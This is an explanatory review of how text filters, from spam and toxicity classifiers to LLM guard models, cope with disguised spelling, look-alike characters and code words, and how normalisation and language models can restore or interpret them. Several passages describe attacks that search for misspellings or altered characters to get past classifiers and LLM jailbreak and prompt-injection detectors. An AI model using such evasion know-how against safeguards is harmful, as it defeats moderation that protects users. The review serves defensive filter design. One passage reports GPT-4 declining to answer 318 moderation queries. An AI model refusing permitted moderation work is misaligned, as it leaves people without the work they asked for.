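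People use only a fraction of the possible misspellings, which suggests training classifiers on the ones they use. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) searched more than 18 million sentences for words that sounded alike but were spelled differently, and collected over 600,000 human-written alterations. They also tested TextBugger, an older program that generates misspellings. It produced about 152,000 variants of offensive words, but only 7.1% of them appeared in a collection of 34 million news comments. A classifier trained on such output would learn mostly from spellings that people rarely write.

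Le and colleagues took a classifier based on BERT, a language model widely used for sorting text, and retrained it with altered spellings from a separate collection. They then attacked it with a program that tried spellings people had actually used until one worked. The attack success rate on toxic comments was 72% before retraining and 41% after. When the attacker could also use TextBugger's misspellings, the rate was 82% before and 72% after. The retrained model had therefore learned something general about how people respell words, but this helped much less when the attacker could also use other kinds of alteration.

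Another of their defences failed in a similar way. It converted each word into a code for its sound, so that "republikan" and "republican" looked identical. Altered spellings that people actually use, which mostly preserve the sound, got past it only 14% of the time. Once the attacker could also add ordinary typos, which often change the sound, the rate rose to 86%.

Gröndahl and colleagues altered only the hateful comments in their test sets, so their results don't show whether retraining also made the classifiers flag harmless comments with typos. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) has a more informative design. It compares classifiers trained on plain text, disguised text and both, and tests them separately on plain and disguised text, which can show whether a classifier has become better with disguises but worse with normal writing. Developers should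 also test harmless comments with altered spelling, since sex educators and people who make typos will send them.

### Models that read characters

Developers can instead have the model work from characters or bytes, so that a small change in spelling leaves most of the input unchanged. "Idiot" and "idiiot" both contain "idi" and "iot", and a model that has learned to associate those sequences with insults may recognize the misspelling without having seen it before.

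Both character-based classifiers in the table held up better than the word-based ones, but part of their advantage may have come from the data. They worked on Wikipedia comments averaging 84 words, while the word-based classifiers worked on tweets averaging 20. Longer comments may contain more evidence that a bad alteration leaves intact.

Lees and colleagues built the byte-based version of Perspective. It uses blocks of one to four bytes at each position, rather than a fixed vocabulary, and learns how much weight to give each block size. They compared it with other models on English comments in which they had replaced up to half the letters with readable substitutes, such as "4" or "@" for "a". Every model did worse as more letters were replaced, but the byte-based one did best at every level.

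They then retrained two models on comments with 30% of the letters replaced. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, given here as a percentage. The byte-based model reached 86.0, as good as its score on plain text before retraining. A model built on word parts reached 84.5, which was 2.1 points below its score on plain text. The gap of 1.5 points between the two models is small, so a developer who already has a model based on word parts might reasonably retrain it before replacing it. The training and test comments used the same list of substitutes, so the test doesn't show how either model would handle new ones.

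Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, came to the opposite conclusion about character-based models. They had models classify film reviews as positive or negative, while a program tried each permitted one-letter change to a review until the model gave the wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6% for a word-based model, from 70.3% to 32.6% for a character-based one, and from 90.3% to 45.8% for BERT, which uses word parts.

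The results differ because the attackers chose their misspellings differently. Gröndahl and colleagues altered each comment without using the classifier's output, and a character-based model handles that well because most character sequences survive. Pruthi and colleagues searched for the worst-case misspellings. A word-based model treats nearly all misspellings of "beautiful" as the same unknown word, so the search has few options. A character-based model receives a different input for each misspelling, and one of them may well fool it. Character-based models are therefore a good choice against careless typing and copied disguises, but a poor defence on their own against someone who can see the scores and keep trying.

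### Recognising the word first

Pruthi and colleagues proposed placing a separate model in front of the classifier to predict which word the writer meant. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "stuipd" and "stupid" are represented identically. The model processes the whole sentence in this form and predicts a correctly spelled word at each position. One version replaces any word it can't identify with a neutral word such as "a", which gives an attacker fewer ways to influence the classifier.

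With this version in front of BERT, accuracy under the one-letter attack rose from 45.8% to 75.0%, compared with only 47.0% after adversarial training. When the attacker could only swap neighbouring letters, accuracy stayed at 88.3%, the same as on unaltered reviews. Developers can train such a model on any ordinary text, without toxicity labels, and use it with several classifiers.

Pruthi and colleagues also found that the most accurate word recogniser was not always the best defence. A version that used a second, larger model for rare words got 6.9% of words wrong, against 10.6% for the neutral-word version, but BERT's accuracy was slightly lower with it, at 73.0%. They attributed this to sensitivity, the number of different outputs a recogniser produces from a set of misspellings, divided by the number of misspellings. The more accurate version had a sensitivity of 14.7%, against 11.3%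 for the neutral-word version, so it gave an attacker more outputs to choose from.

The neutral word lowered BERT's accuracy on correctly spelled text from 89% to 84% in a second task, judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, because it replaced some names. The attacks did not change first or last letters, or any word shorter than four letters, so a spaced-out word or a digit at the start of a word would need a different repair.

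### Perspective after 2017

Perspective got better at scoring the published examples. In 2018 Gröndahl and colleagues entered the same nine altered phrases and got an average score of 72%, up from 14%. "Idiiot" scored 94% and "stuipd" 82%. Dots inside words were still a problem, with "st.upid" at 38% and "mo.ron" at 64%. Ye, Le and Lee (2023) report in *NoisyHate* that "mo.ron" had reached 86% by 2022.

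Those phrases had been public for years, so they are weak evidence about spellings that Jigsaw had never seen. For a better test, Ye and colleagues took toxic comments from a standard collection and replaced one important word in each with a misspelling that people had used on social media. Paid reviewers removed the unconvincing ones, leaving 1,339. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of the plain versions and 67.2% of the altered ones. A BERT classifier caught 55.7% of the altered versions. All the comments were toxic, so the test does not measure the false positive rate.

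The effect of misspellings on a classifier depends heavily on who or what chooses them. Le and colleagues tested Perspective on 200 toxic texts and reported a score of 0.95 on the plain versions. With human-written misspellings of randomly chosen words, the score fell to 0.90 when they altered a quarter of each sentence and 0.82 when they altered half. When a program picked the most damaging words and spellings, the score fell to 0.12. A filter's builder could honestly quote any of these figures, so buyers should ask how the testers chose the misspellings.

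Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) write in *Not-in-Perspective* that Perspective "has not significantly improved" since 2017. This seems to contradict the record of improvement, but they tested negation rather than spelling. They inserted "not" before the toxic words in about 800 comments, and Perspective rated only 0.3% of the results as non-toxic. The toxicity score of one negated phrase from 2017 had risen from 73% to 80%. Their remedy divides a sentence into segments and reverses the score of any toxic segment that follows a "not", which raised the share rated non-toxic to between 82% and 87%.

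The 0.3% probably exaggerates the problem, since a very abusive comment can still be rude after someone inserts "not" in a few places. The measurements may also be old, because the latest access date the paper gives for a web source is April 2022. The paper is still good evidence that Perspective kept reacting to individual words, but not that it handled misspellings as badly as in 2017. The scores from 2018 and 2022 show that it had improved.

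The byte-based model may have contributed little to the improvement in English. When Lees and colleagues deployed it in December 2021, it handled ten newly added languages, while the languages already available, including English, kept their existing models. They planned to move those languages to the new model later.

Perspective will close at the end of December 2026, and Jigsaw won't directly help sites move to a replacement. Before then, a site that uses Perspective should score a few hundred of its own comments, in both plain and altered spelling, and keep the results. A threshold of 0.8 in Perspective doesn't carry over to another product, and without those results the site won't know whether the new filter misses more than the old one did.

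### Newer moderation models

The likely replacements, language models and guard models, have usually seen far more misspelled text than the classifiers of 2017, and many can explain what "idiiot" means if asked. But they may still miss it when screening text. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) found that guard models often missed text with altered characters, though some did much better than others.

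*SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested twelve language models as moderators on matched pairs of Chinese texts, one plain and one with altered characters. Accuracy was 6.1 percentage points lower on the altered versions, and the gap stayed between 5.6 and 6.9 points when any one model was left out. The models missed more harmful texts and flagged more harmless ones, so people who disguise words for innocent reasons may be making their posts more likely to be flagged.

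A filter may be hard to fool only because it flags more of everything. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight systems, including GPT-6 Astra and a commercial classifier called Jev. Jev was the hardest to manipulate when screening requests to a chatbot, but it flagged 27% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the general-purpose language models. Those harmless requests were written to resemble harmful ones, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use. Jev was much easier to manipulate on phishing emails. It caught only 62% of them even when they had not been manipulated, while three of the language models caught between 77% and 81%. Most of the manipulations added text to a message without changing its spelling, so the results are only a partial guide to the effects of misspelling.

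Li and colleagues also sent the same unaltered text to each system more than once and counted how often its answer changed. Other testers of altered spelling should do the same, because some of these systems can flag a comment one day and pass the identical comment the next. A tester who sends each version only once will mistakenly attribute such a change to the spelling.

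## Restoring the original spelling before filtering

A developer who finds disguised text getting past a filter has three options. They can add the altered spellings to the filter's list, but the list then needs constant upkeep. They can convert altered text back to standard spelling before the filter scores it, which is called normalisation, but this takes computing time and wrongly changes some innocent words. Or they can leave the text alone and count the disguise itself as evidence against the message. This needs few resources and has worked well on spam, but it penalises everyone who disguises words for harmless reasons.

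### Listing the variants

The usual argument against lists is the number of possible spellings of "Viagra", mentioned earlier. Rob Cockerham, who published the count, first multiplied the number of characters that could stand for each letter (3 for V, 12 for I, 17 for each A, 2 for G and 3 for R) to get 62,424. Allowing any of 192 printable characters in each of the seven positions before, between and after the letters multiplies this by 192⁷, to about 6 × 10²⁰.

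Most of those are unreadable. Brian Hayes also checked in American Scientist how many spellings spammers actually used. He found 113 in about 10,000 spam messages, then searched for each one in the 88,324 spams he had received over three years. The plain spellings were by far the most common. "V1agra" appeared more than 400 times, and only a few spellings appeared just once. *Exploiting Spammer's Tactics of Obfuscations for Better Corporate Level Spam Filtering*, a 2006 presentation by Sharma and Lewis from the email security company Proofpoint, describes a collection of 67,907 disguised words built around 727 words that spammers often hide, or about 93 spellings per word. A computer can search a list that size almost instantly.

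The main problem with lists is that they lag behind spammers, because somebody has to notice a new spelling before adding it. Hayes found that spammers often used a spelling for a few months and then set it aside. Patterns can cover many spellings at once, but they still miss some. In 2005, Lee and Ng reported in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* that patterns from a rule generator for the spam filter SpamAssassin missed 6 of 12 real disguises. Spammers could also use a short program to give every message its own spelling. Hayes saw only faint traces of this, but people building filters can't assume it will stay rare.

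### Cleaning up the text, step by step

Normalisation usually combines several repairs, because each undoes only one kind of change. The table lists them in a sensible order, with an example of the harm each can do.

| Step | What it repairs | Harmless text it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode compatibility forms | "ｉｄｉｏｔ" in wide letters becomes "idiot" | "2⁵ = 32" becomes "25 = 32" |
| Look-alike tables | "idiot" with a Cyrillic "о" gets a Latin one | Russian "сор" ("litter") becomes "cop" |
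| Removing invisible characters | "idiot" with a hidden character inside becomes plain "idiot" | Some Persian words turn into other words |
| Rejoining split words | "i d i o t" becomes "idiot" | "vitamins A B C" becomes "vitamins ABC" |
| Approximate matching | "idiott" counts as "idiot" | "idiom" counts as "idiot" |

Unicode, the standard that gives every character its own number, includes several versions of many letters, such as wide ones for use alongside Chinese text. Compatibility normalisation replaces these with the ordinary letter. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns that programmers must not apply it "blindly" to arbitrary text, because it can remove distinctions that matter, like the exponent in the table. Normalisation also doesn't change plain keyboard characters, so "idi0t" stays as it is.

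Compatibility normalisation doesn't convert letters from other alphabets either. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested this on a detector of machine-written text. Look-alike letters fooled the detector 41% of the time, both before and after compatibility normalisation. A look-alike table cut the rate to 2%. *Fighting unicode-obfuscated spam* (2007) had already described a prototype that converted look-alikes to a common form before SpamAssassin checked the message.

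The standard look-alike table comes with the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). To calculate a word's "skeleton", a program separates accents from their letters, drops invisible characters and uses the table to replace every remaining character with a representative of its look-alike group. Two words with the same skeleton look alike, so "paypal" matches a version with a Cyrillic letter in place of each "a".

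Skeletons work for comparing one word with another but make poor input for a classifier trained on ordinary spelling. The table turns the digit 1 into the letter "l", so "id1ot" becomes "idlot". According to *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, by the developer paultendo, it also turns "m" into "rn", so "moron" becomes "rnoron".

This may help explain a result in *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026), which cleaned disguised text before giving it to nine detectors of machine writing. Unicode's full table removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, while a hand-picked table of 47 pairs removed only 61.8%. But the full table made four of the nine detectors label more unaltered human text as machine-written, and the small table did not. The small table is therefore a better starting point when the cleaned text goes to a classifier, and the full table is better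 kept for comparing words with a list.

The order of the steps matters too. paultendo found 31 characters that compatibility normalisation and the look-alike table convert differently. One is the old-fashioned long s, "ſ", which stands for "s" but looks like "f". Applying compatibility normalisation first turns "ſtupid" into "stupid", while applying the look-alike table first turns it into "ftupid".

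Reversing leetspeak requires a separate table that maps digits to letters. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026), a system for detecting toxicity in gaming chat, still converts 1 to "i", 3 to "e", 4 to "a", 5 to "s" and 7 to "t" before doing anything else. Applying such a table to every number would turn "room 455" into "room ass". Converting digits only in words that also contain letters avoids this. But a fixed table maps each digit to only one letter, so it can't correctly restore both "id1ot", where 1 stands for "i", and "he11o", where it stands for "l".

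Invisible characters are the easiest disguise to undo. Shill and Nandi inserted them throughout a set of documents, and removing them restored 97% of the documents exactly. Cleaning can also protect people who pick up these characters unknowingly, for instance by copying text from a web page. One detector, set to flag 1% of unaltered human-written documents, flagged 98% of the human-written documents that contained invisible characters. Cleaning brought the rate back to 1%.

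Some languages need invisible characters, however. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with an invisible character in the middle and "names of" without it. Removing a similar character spoils the appearance of "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala. A filter can avoid most of this harm by removing invisible characters only between Latin letters. It should also clean a copy of the text and publish the original.

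Rejoining split words is harder, because spaces and punctuation usually mean something. A fairly safe rule joins runs of single letters, since English has few one-letter words. It turns "f r e e p i z z a" into "freepizza", which the filter then needs a dictionary to split into two words. Looser rules quickly produce false matches. Hayes showed that a filter allowing any number of extra characters between the letters of "Viagra" would also match "vicar general".

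Approximate matching looks for words that are close to a listed word. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one word into another. Edit distance treats all edits alike, so "idiom" is as close to "idiot" as "idi0t" is. It also handles scrambled letters poorly, since the disguised word "mrogtgae" and the ordinary word "mortal" are both three edits from "mortgage". Sharma and Lewis therefore ignored letter order and divided the number of letters two words share by the total in both, counting shared letters once. "Mrogtgae" scores 1 against "mortgage", and "mortal" scores about 0.56.

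### Other alphabets and accents

A table that replaces look-alike letters with Latin ones to protect English readers can garble a Russian post, because many Cyrillic letters look like Latin ones. The Unicode Consortium warns that a simple check for look-alikes is likely to flag large numbers of legitimate words in both alphabets. Converting only words that mix the two alphabets would leave ordinary Russian intact, but it would miss a word written entirely in Cyrillic letters that looks English, such as the Consortium's example, "scope". A filter could treat such a word as suspicious when the rest of the sentence is in English.

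Removing accents causes similar trouble. The cleaning procedure in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another detector of machine-written text, does this. In Spanish it turns "año" ("year") into "ano" ("anus"), so a filter that removed accents could flag New Year greetings. For each language they serve, builders should leave out any cleaning steps that change what words mean.

### Decoding a word with probabilities

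A person reading "id1ot" knows that 1 often stands for "i" and that "idiot" is a word. Lee and Ng built a program that uses both kinds of knowledge. It is a hidden Markov model, which describes a process that moves through hidden states and produces visible symbols. Here the hidden states are the letters the spammer intended, and the symbols are the characters in the email. A transition probability is the chance of moving from one state to another. An emission probability is the chance that a move produces a particular character.

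Each state is a position in a dictionary word, such as the third letter of "idiot". Words that start with the same letters share the states for those letters, so a dictionary of 45,475 words needs only 110,919 states. The transition probabilities come from how often each word occurs in a large collection of email.

Lee and Ng estimated the emission probabilities from 160 lines of spam whose intended text they wrote out by hand. Because so few lines can't contain every substitution, the model estimates how likely a character is to stand for a letter from whether the two are identical, look alike or sound alike. This lets it handle look-alikes that never appeared in those lines.

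The model can also stay in one state while producing another character, which accounts for inserted dots and repeated letters. It can move to another state without producing anything, which accounts for dropped letters. The model treats a space as another character, so it can use the same calculation to find where words begin and end. It turned "re xe finance" into "refinance" this way.

As a toy example, suppose the dictionary contains only "idiot" (40% of uses), "idler" (40%) and "idiom" (20%), and the program has to decode "id1o+". The first two characters fit all three words equally well, so the table shows the calculation only for the last three characters. It uses invented emission probabilities and ignores insertions and deletions. At each step, the program multiplies the running total by a transition probability and then an emission probability.

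| Next character | "idiot" | "idiom" | "idler" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | the same | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 |
| o | 0.03 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.027 | the same | 0.04 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0004 |
| + | 0.027 × 0.67 × 0.03 = 0.00054 | 0.027 × 0.33 × 0.0003 = 0.0000027 | 0.0004 × 1 × 0.0003 = 0.00000012 |

In the first row, 0.6 is the share of uses in which "i" follows "id", and 0.05 is the chance that a spammer writes that "i" as 1. "Idler" is the most probable word at this point, because 1 looks more like "l" than "i". The "o" then practically rules out "idler". The plus sign looks like "t", not "m", so "idiot" ends up 200 times as probable as "idiom".

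If the last character had been a plain "m", the final step would have multiplied the score for "idiom" by 0.33 × 0.9 and the score for "idiot" by 0.67 × 0.0003. The program would have left the harmless word unchanged, which simply counting edits can't guarantee.

With a real dictionary, there are far too many possible routes to calculate each one separately, so the Viterbi algorithm keeps only the most probable route to each state. A less probable route to the same state can never become the best one, because everything that follows is the same for both. After the last character, the program traces the best route backwards and outputs its letters. Even so, Lee and Ng's program processed only about 10 characters a second until they made it drop unpromising routes early, which raised the speed to 240.

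They tested it on 606 lines of real spam containing 849 altered words, and it restored 796 of them (93.8%). It did best on inserted characters (96.0%) and worst on substituted ones (90.9%).

In the same results, the program got 4,542 of all 4,805 words right. It got 210 of the 3,956 unaltered words wrong, an error rate of 5.3%, or about one in nineteen.

Names and rare words are especially likely to be damaged, because the system can only output words in its dictionary. "Panasonic" became "pan sonic", "dieting" became "editing", and the tennis player Kournikova became "our nikolai". Lee and Ng tried a second version that could also spell out unknown words letter by letter. By the same subtraction, it damaged 145 unaltered words instead of 210, but it restored 15 fewer of the altered ones.

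They considered the damage harmless for spam filtering because they never saw an innocent word turn into a typical spam word. But all their test lines were spam. Personal mail probably contains more names, and a moderator looking for insults has a different list of dangerous words, so each filter builder would have to measure the damage again.

The program also ignored neighbouring words. It decoded a garbled "we can guarantee" as "the cuban guarantee". Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser, which uses the whole sentence, would have had a better chance of avoiding this mistake.

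At 240 characters a second, a 2,400-character email takes ten seconds, so a company receiving 100,000 such emails a day would have needed about a dozen computers just for this step. Sharma and Lewis rejected the method as too slow. In *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation*, Lee, Jeong and Choi greatly reduced the number of states by grouping those with the same emission probabilities, and reported that accuracy stayed high. Computers are also much faster now, so the damage to ordinary words is the more serious objection.

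### Repair in front of a toxicity classifier

Soon after Hosseini and colleagues showed that misspellings could fool Perspective, Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, tried repairing the spelling before filtering. They took the 24 sample comments on Perspective's website that scored above 60% for toxicity. A program altered these comments by replacing letters with look-alikes, inserting separators and repeating letters. It generated 1,000 versions of each comment at a corruption rate of 50% and 1,000 at 99%, the rate at which it changed nearly every letter of the toxic words.

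Perspective alone gave an average score of about 0.5 or less to 18 of the 24 comments at the lower rate and 22 at the higher. The researchers then ran the comments through a filter called TextPatrol before Perspective scored them. TextPatrol searched for approximate matches to a list of toxic terms and replaced them with the plain spelling. This brought the average score back to within 0.03 of the original for all but three comments at the lower rate and all but four at the higher. The largest remaining drop was 0.26. Processing time nearly doubled, partly because each comment now went to two web services.

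The test favored the filter. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano built the filter's word list by running every word of the 24 original comments through Perspective and keeping those that scored above 50%, so the filter had every important word in advance. They also generated the altered versions with a scheme from the earlier paper that introduced the filter. Real users use words and tricks that nobody has listed. The filter couldn't handle swapped letters, so "stuipd" would still have got past it. The experiment included no harmless comments, so it can't show how often the filter mistakes harmless text for an insult.

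The list includes "abortion" and "nationalists". A keyword filter that blocked those words would block a great deal of legitimate argument. Including them in a repair list does much less harm, because the classifier still scores the whole restored comment. A builder can therefore use a much longer list for repair than for blocking.

Spelling repair still helps newer classifiers. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) added a repair step to a Polish safety classifier without retraining it. Disguises then changed the classifier's answer in two-thirds fewer cases. Its F1 score on disguised text, averaged over five categories of harmful content, rose by 6.9 percentage points.

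*DeBERTa-ConPara* advises builders who also train their own classifier not to clean the training data in the same way. An earlier version of the detector cleaned text both in training and in use, but cleaning the training data removed disguised examples that the model could have learned from. The final version trains on raw text and cleans only the text it receives in use. This gives it some protection against disguises that the cleaning misses.

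A builder could also ask a language model to rewrite the text in ordinary spelling. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* includes this as a test, along with a harder one in which the model must also remove the toxicity. A filter needs only the spelling restored, since a politer version would hide the insult from the classifier. Rewriting every message would take a lot of compute, so it makes more sense to rewrite only the few that a less demanding check finds suspicious.

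Restoring the original spelling doesn't help when people use different words altogether. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) examined toxic posts on the Chinese platform Weibo by fans of otome games, a kind of romance game. Nearly 40% of the toxic passages used some form of evasion. Community slang and memes accounted for 26.49% of the toxic passages, and substitutions by sound or appearance for only 5.03%. The paper suggests converting text to Pinyin, the romanised spelling of Mandarin, to catch words that sound alike. Many innocent words also share a pronunciation, so a filter using this method would need context to tell them apart.

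### Treating the disguise as evidence

Normalisation removes the evidence that somebody disguised a word, which can be more useful to a filter than the word itself. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that his filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998. Those are odds of about 65 to 1 and 5,000 to 1, so changing one letter multiplied the odds of spam by about 77. The gap would be smaller for most people, because Graham received a lot of legitimate mail about spam. Breaking up words had a similar effect, and the letter S on its own in a subject line scored 0.9427.

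Graham argued that misspellings would help a spammer only if the spammer was the first to use nearly every one in the message. This argument assumes that recipients report spam and that honest writers rarely use the same spellings. Honest writers rarely used "V1agra" in email, but they commonly use "seggs" on TikTok.

Detecting that text is disguised, without working out what it hides, is less reliable. Lee and Ng trained a simple classifier to tell disguised lines from ordinary ones by counting symbols inside words, words missing from the dictionary and similar clues. It was right 70% of the time on a test set in which half the lines were disguised. A version based on hidden Markov models reached 84%. Typos, web addresses and emoticons are common in ordinary email and produce the same kinds of clues as disguised text.

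Sharma and Lewis got better results by checking only whether a word was a disguised form of one of their 727 listed words. Their classifier used the similarity score described above, along with the word's length, its digits and symbols, and whether it was in the dictionary. It passed its result to the main spam filter, which learned from examples how much weight to give it. On 400,000 spam messages and 112,000 legitimate ones, this halved the amount of missed spam with a negligible increase in false positives. These figures come from a company describing its own product. The method can't find words that have four letters or fewer or aren't on the list.

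Spammers can also leave the spelling alone and rewrite the message in less suspicious language. Graham thought this was the only trick likely to succeed, but expected the effort to put most spammers off. Software could insert random words or break words up, he wrote, but for rewriting "it would take AI to do that". Any spammer can now use a language model to rewrite messages, so a filter that relies on clumsy spelling will mainly catch spammers who don't use one.

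### Choosing a method

The right approach depends mostly on whether ordinary users also disguise words. In business email, honest senders have little reason to write "m0rtgage", so the filter should restore the word and count the disguise against the message. On a social network where many people write "seggs", it should restore the spelling without penalizing the message. A small forum that keeps seeing the same few insults may need only a list and a moderator with time to update it. For a language model's safeguards, cleaning up characters is an easy first step, but it doesn't handle encodings such as Base64, which need a decoder.

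In each case, it is safer to score the original and the cleaned copy separately than to replace the original. For example, the toy classifier in the previous section scored "You are an idiiot" at 0.12 and the correctly spelled version at 0.88. If both versions score above the threshold, the filter can act as usual. If only the cleaned copy does, the text may contain a disguised insult, or the cleaning may have created one, as with "año". A human moderator should review those cases, at least until the builder knows how often each happens.

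Scoring two copies gives a harmless post two chances to be flagged. If scoring the originals wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts and scoring the cleaned copies adds another 1%, the false positive rate rises by half. Before switching the cleaning on, a builder should run it on several thousand harmless posts in every language the site serves, including some with many names, and read each post whose result changes. If most of the changes come from a single step, narrowing or dropping that step is usually better than raising the threshold for everyone.

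## Recognising code words and euphemisms

A filter can recognise a code word only if someone has supplied its meaning or the surrounding words reveal it. Correcting the spelling can't show, for example, that a group of friends uses "free umbrellas" to mean free pizza.

Language models are now fairly good at judging whether a known code word has its hidden meaning in a particular post, but much worse at discovering code words that nobody has reported. Published success rates range from under 1% to over 95%, largely because some studies tested the first task and others tested the second.

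### Glossaries

The simplest aid is a glossary of code words and their meanings. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) presents a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, mostly American, compiled from academic papers, news stories, blogs and wikis. Including variant forms, the glossary has more than 1,000 terms. Each entry gives the hidden meaning, the group that uses the term and a real example. "Cosmopolitan", for instance, means "worldly" to most people and "Jewish" to some antisemites.

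"From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns" used its glossary of dog whistles to test whether such terms get past Perspective, a toxicity classifier. It took 237 hateful sentences with a gap for the name of a group and filled the gap with a plain name, a slur or a dog whistle. Perspective rated the sentences as much less toxic with dog whistles than with plain names.

A keyword filter built from the glossary would find these terms, but it would also flag every innocent use of them. For *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) collected all the tweets containing "smack", slang for heroin, from a 1% sample of Twitter in September 2022. One of the researchers read all 5,895 and found that 28 concerned opioids, so a filter that flagged "smack" would have been wrong more than 99% of the time.

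Glossaries also have low recall, which is the share of relevant posts that a method finds. Carpenter and colleagues tested six published drug glossaries on 4,062 tweets, 114 of which concerned opioids. The glossaries found between 5% and 39% of those 114. Two didn't include "fentanyl" or "opioid", and only one included "norcos", the plural of a brand name. Four language models found between 69% and 97%, but the comparison favours GPT-4 because the researchers had included in the test set every tweet it flagged and only a small sample of those it didn't.

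### Guessing the hidden word

A program can also look for words that appear where a forbidden word would fit. Early versions used word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, so the program could suggest the words closest to "methamphetamine" as possible code words. But word2vec has only one list of numbers per word, so if most people who write "ice" mean frozen water, the numbers for "ice" will mostly reflect that meaning rather than the drug.

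Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, used a masked language model instead. This kind of model is trained to predict hidden words in ordinary text from the rest of the sentence, so its predictions depend on the particular sentence. Zhu and colleagues further trained BERT on posts from the forums they were studying, so that it learned how members wrote.

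Their method needs a large collection of posts and a list of plain names for the forbidden things, but no examples of code words. It works in three steps:

1. The program finds every sentence that contains a plain name and hides the name.
2. It discards sentences that could be about anything. A sentence stays only if the model ranks one of the plain names among its five likeliest words for the gap.
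3. For each remaining sentence, the model calculates how probable every word in its vocabulary would be in the gap. The program adds up each word's probabilities and ranks the words by their totals.

Suppose a forum has banned talk of pizza, and its members have started writing "umbrella". The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Sentence with "pizza" hidden | Kept? | "umbrella" | "burger" | "job" |
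|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ___ came with extra cheese | yes | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| He burnt the ___ in the oven | yes | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Why is it so hard to find a good ___? | no | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Total for the kept sentences | | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

"Umbrella" comes first because people on this forum write about umbrellas with extra cheese. Without the second step, "job" would also have scored 0.20. "Burger" comes a close second although it is not a code word, which is the method's typical mistake. In the real experiment, "alcohol" and "cigarettes" likewise ranked highly among the drug terms.

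Zhu and colleagues ran the program on 1.27 million Reddit posts about drugs and dark-web markets, and checked its suggestions against a list of slang from the US Drug Enforcement Administration. Five of its top ten suggestions were correct, as were 36 of its top hundred. Word2vec got one of its top ten right, and a version of the program without the second step got three. The official list was incomplete, so these scores are slightly too low. The researchers examined ten supposed errors and counted only five as real ones.

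They also tried to identify which of 33 drugs each code word stood for. The program's first choice was right 20% of the time, compared with 3% for random guessing. That is too unreliable for a moderator who needs to know the exact drug, but a site that bans all drug sales may only need the general topic.

The method did worse on hate speech, where it produced many false matches. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because "pot" always means the same drug, while people use racial slurs loosely and interchangeably with ordinary swear words. The method also can't propose words that lack their own entry in BERT's vocabulary. *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (Song, Jang and colleagues, 2025) found that it missed "valium" and "oxy" for this reason. It also proposed "met", apparently because BERT cuts "meth" into "met" and "h".

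Song and colleagues built a program that evaluates each noun in the context of its sentence, without a list of code words. They started from 46 plain drug names and trained a model on sentences with those names hidden, so that it learned what sentences about drugs look like. A sentence such as "Oh boy do I love ketamine" is ambiguous when the drug name is hidden, because "Fridays" would fit just as well. A second model therefore assesses the word itself, but its output counts for at most a tenth of the result.

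Two annotators from a cybersecurity company marked the drug terms in 1,000 Reddit sentences to compare methods. None of the sentences contained any of the 46 plain names. Precision is the share of a method's flags that are correct.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| List produced by word2vec | 89% | 24% |
| List produced by Zhu and colleagues' method | 59% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini with detailed instructions | 43% | 79% |
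| Song and colleagues' program | 67% | 62% |

Both lists missed about three-quarters of the drug terms. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, missed far fewer, but more than half of the words it flagged weren't drug terms. Song and colleagues' program had the best balance between finding drug terms and avoiding false flags, but the share of drug terms it found fell to 34% when it was given only 23 of its 46 starting names.

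### Asking a language model to read the passage

A larger language model can make this judgement without special training. Carpenter and colleagues gave tweets to four models and asked them to reason about whether each one referred to opioid use. In a second request, they asked for a one-word answer of yes, no or unsure. The table shows the results for the 5,895 "smack" tweets, counting "unsure" as no.

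| Method | Opioid tweets flagged (of 28) | Other tweets flagged (of 5,867) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 28 | 5,867 |
| GPT-4 | 23 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 45 |

GPT-5 missed three relevant tweets and wrongly flagged five, all of which the human annotator had been unsure about. Even Gemini, the least precise of the four models, reduced the number of tweets for a moderator to read from 5,895 to 72.

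Human judgement is an imperfect standard here. A second researcher labelled 2,000 of the tweets and agreed only moderately well with the first. In another part of the study, all four models flagged a tweet mentioning "actavis" that the annotator had marked as unrelated. The models were probably right, because a company of that name used to make a codeine cough syrup.

GPT-4 returned no answer for 318 of the "smack" tweets, usually because of its content restrictions. Only two of those tweets concerned opioids, so treating them all as irrelevant did little harm here. But a model that won't respond to violent or sexual text is an awkward choice for moderating it, and anyone building such a filter has to decide how to handle posts that get no answer.

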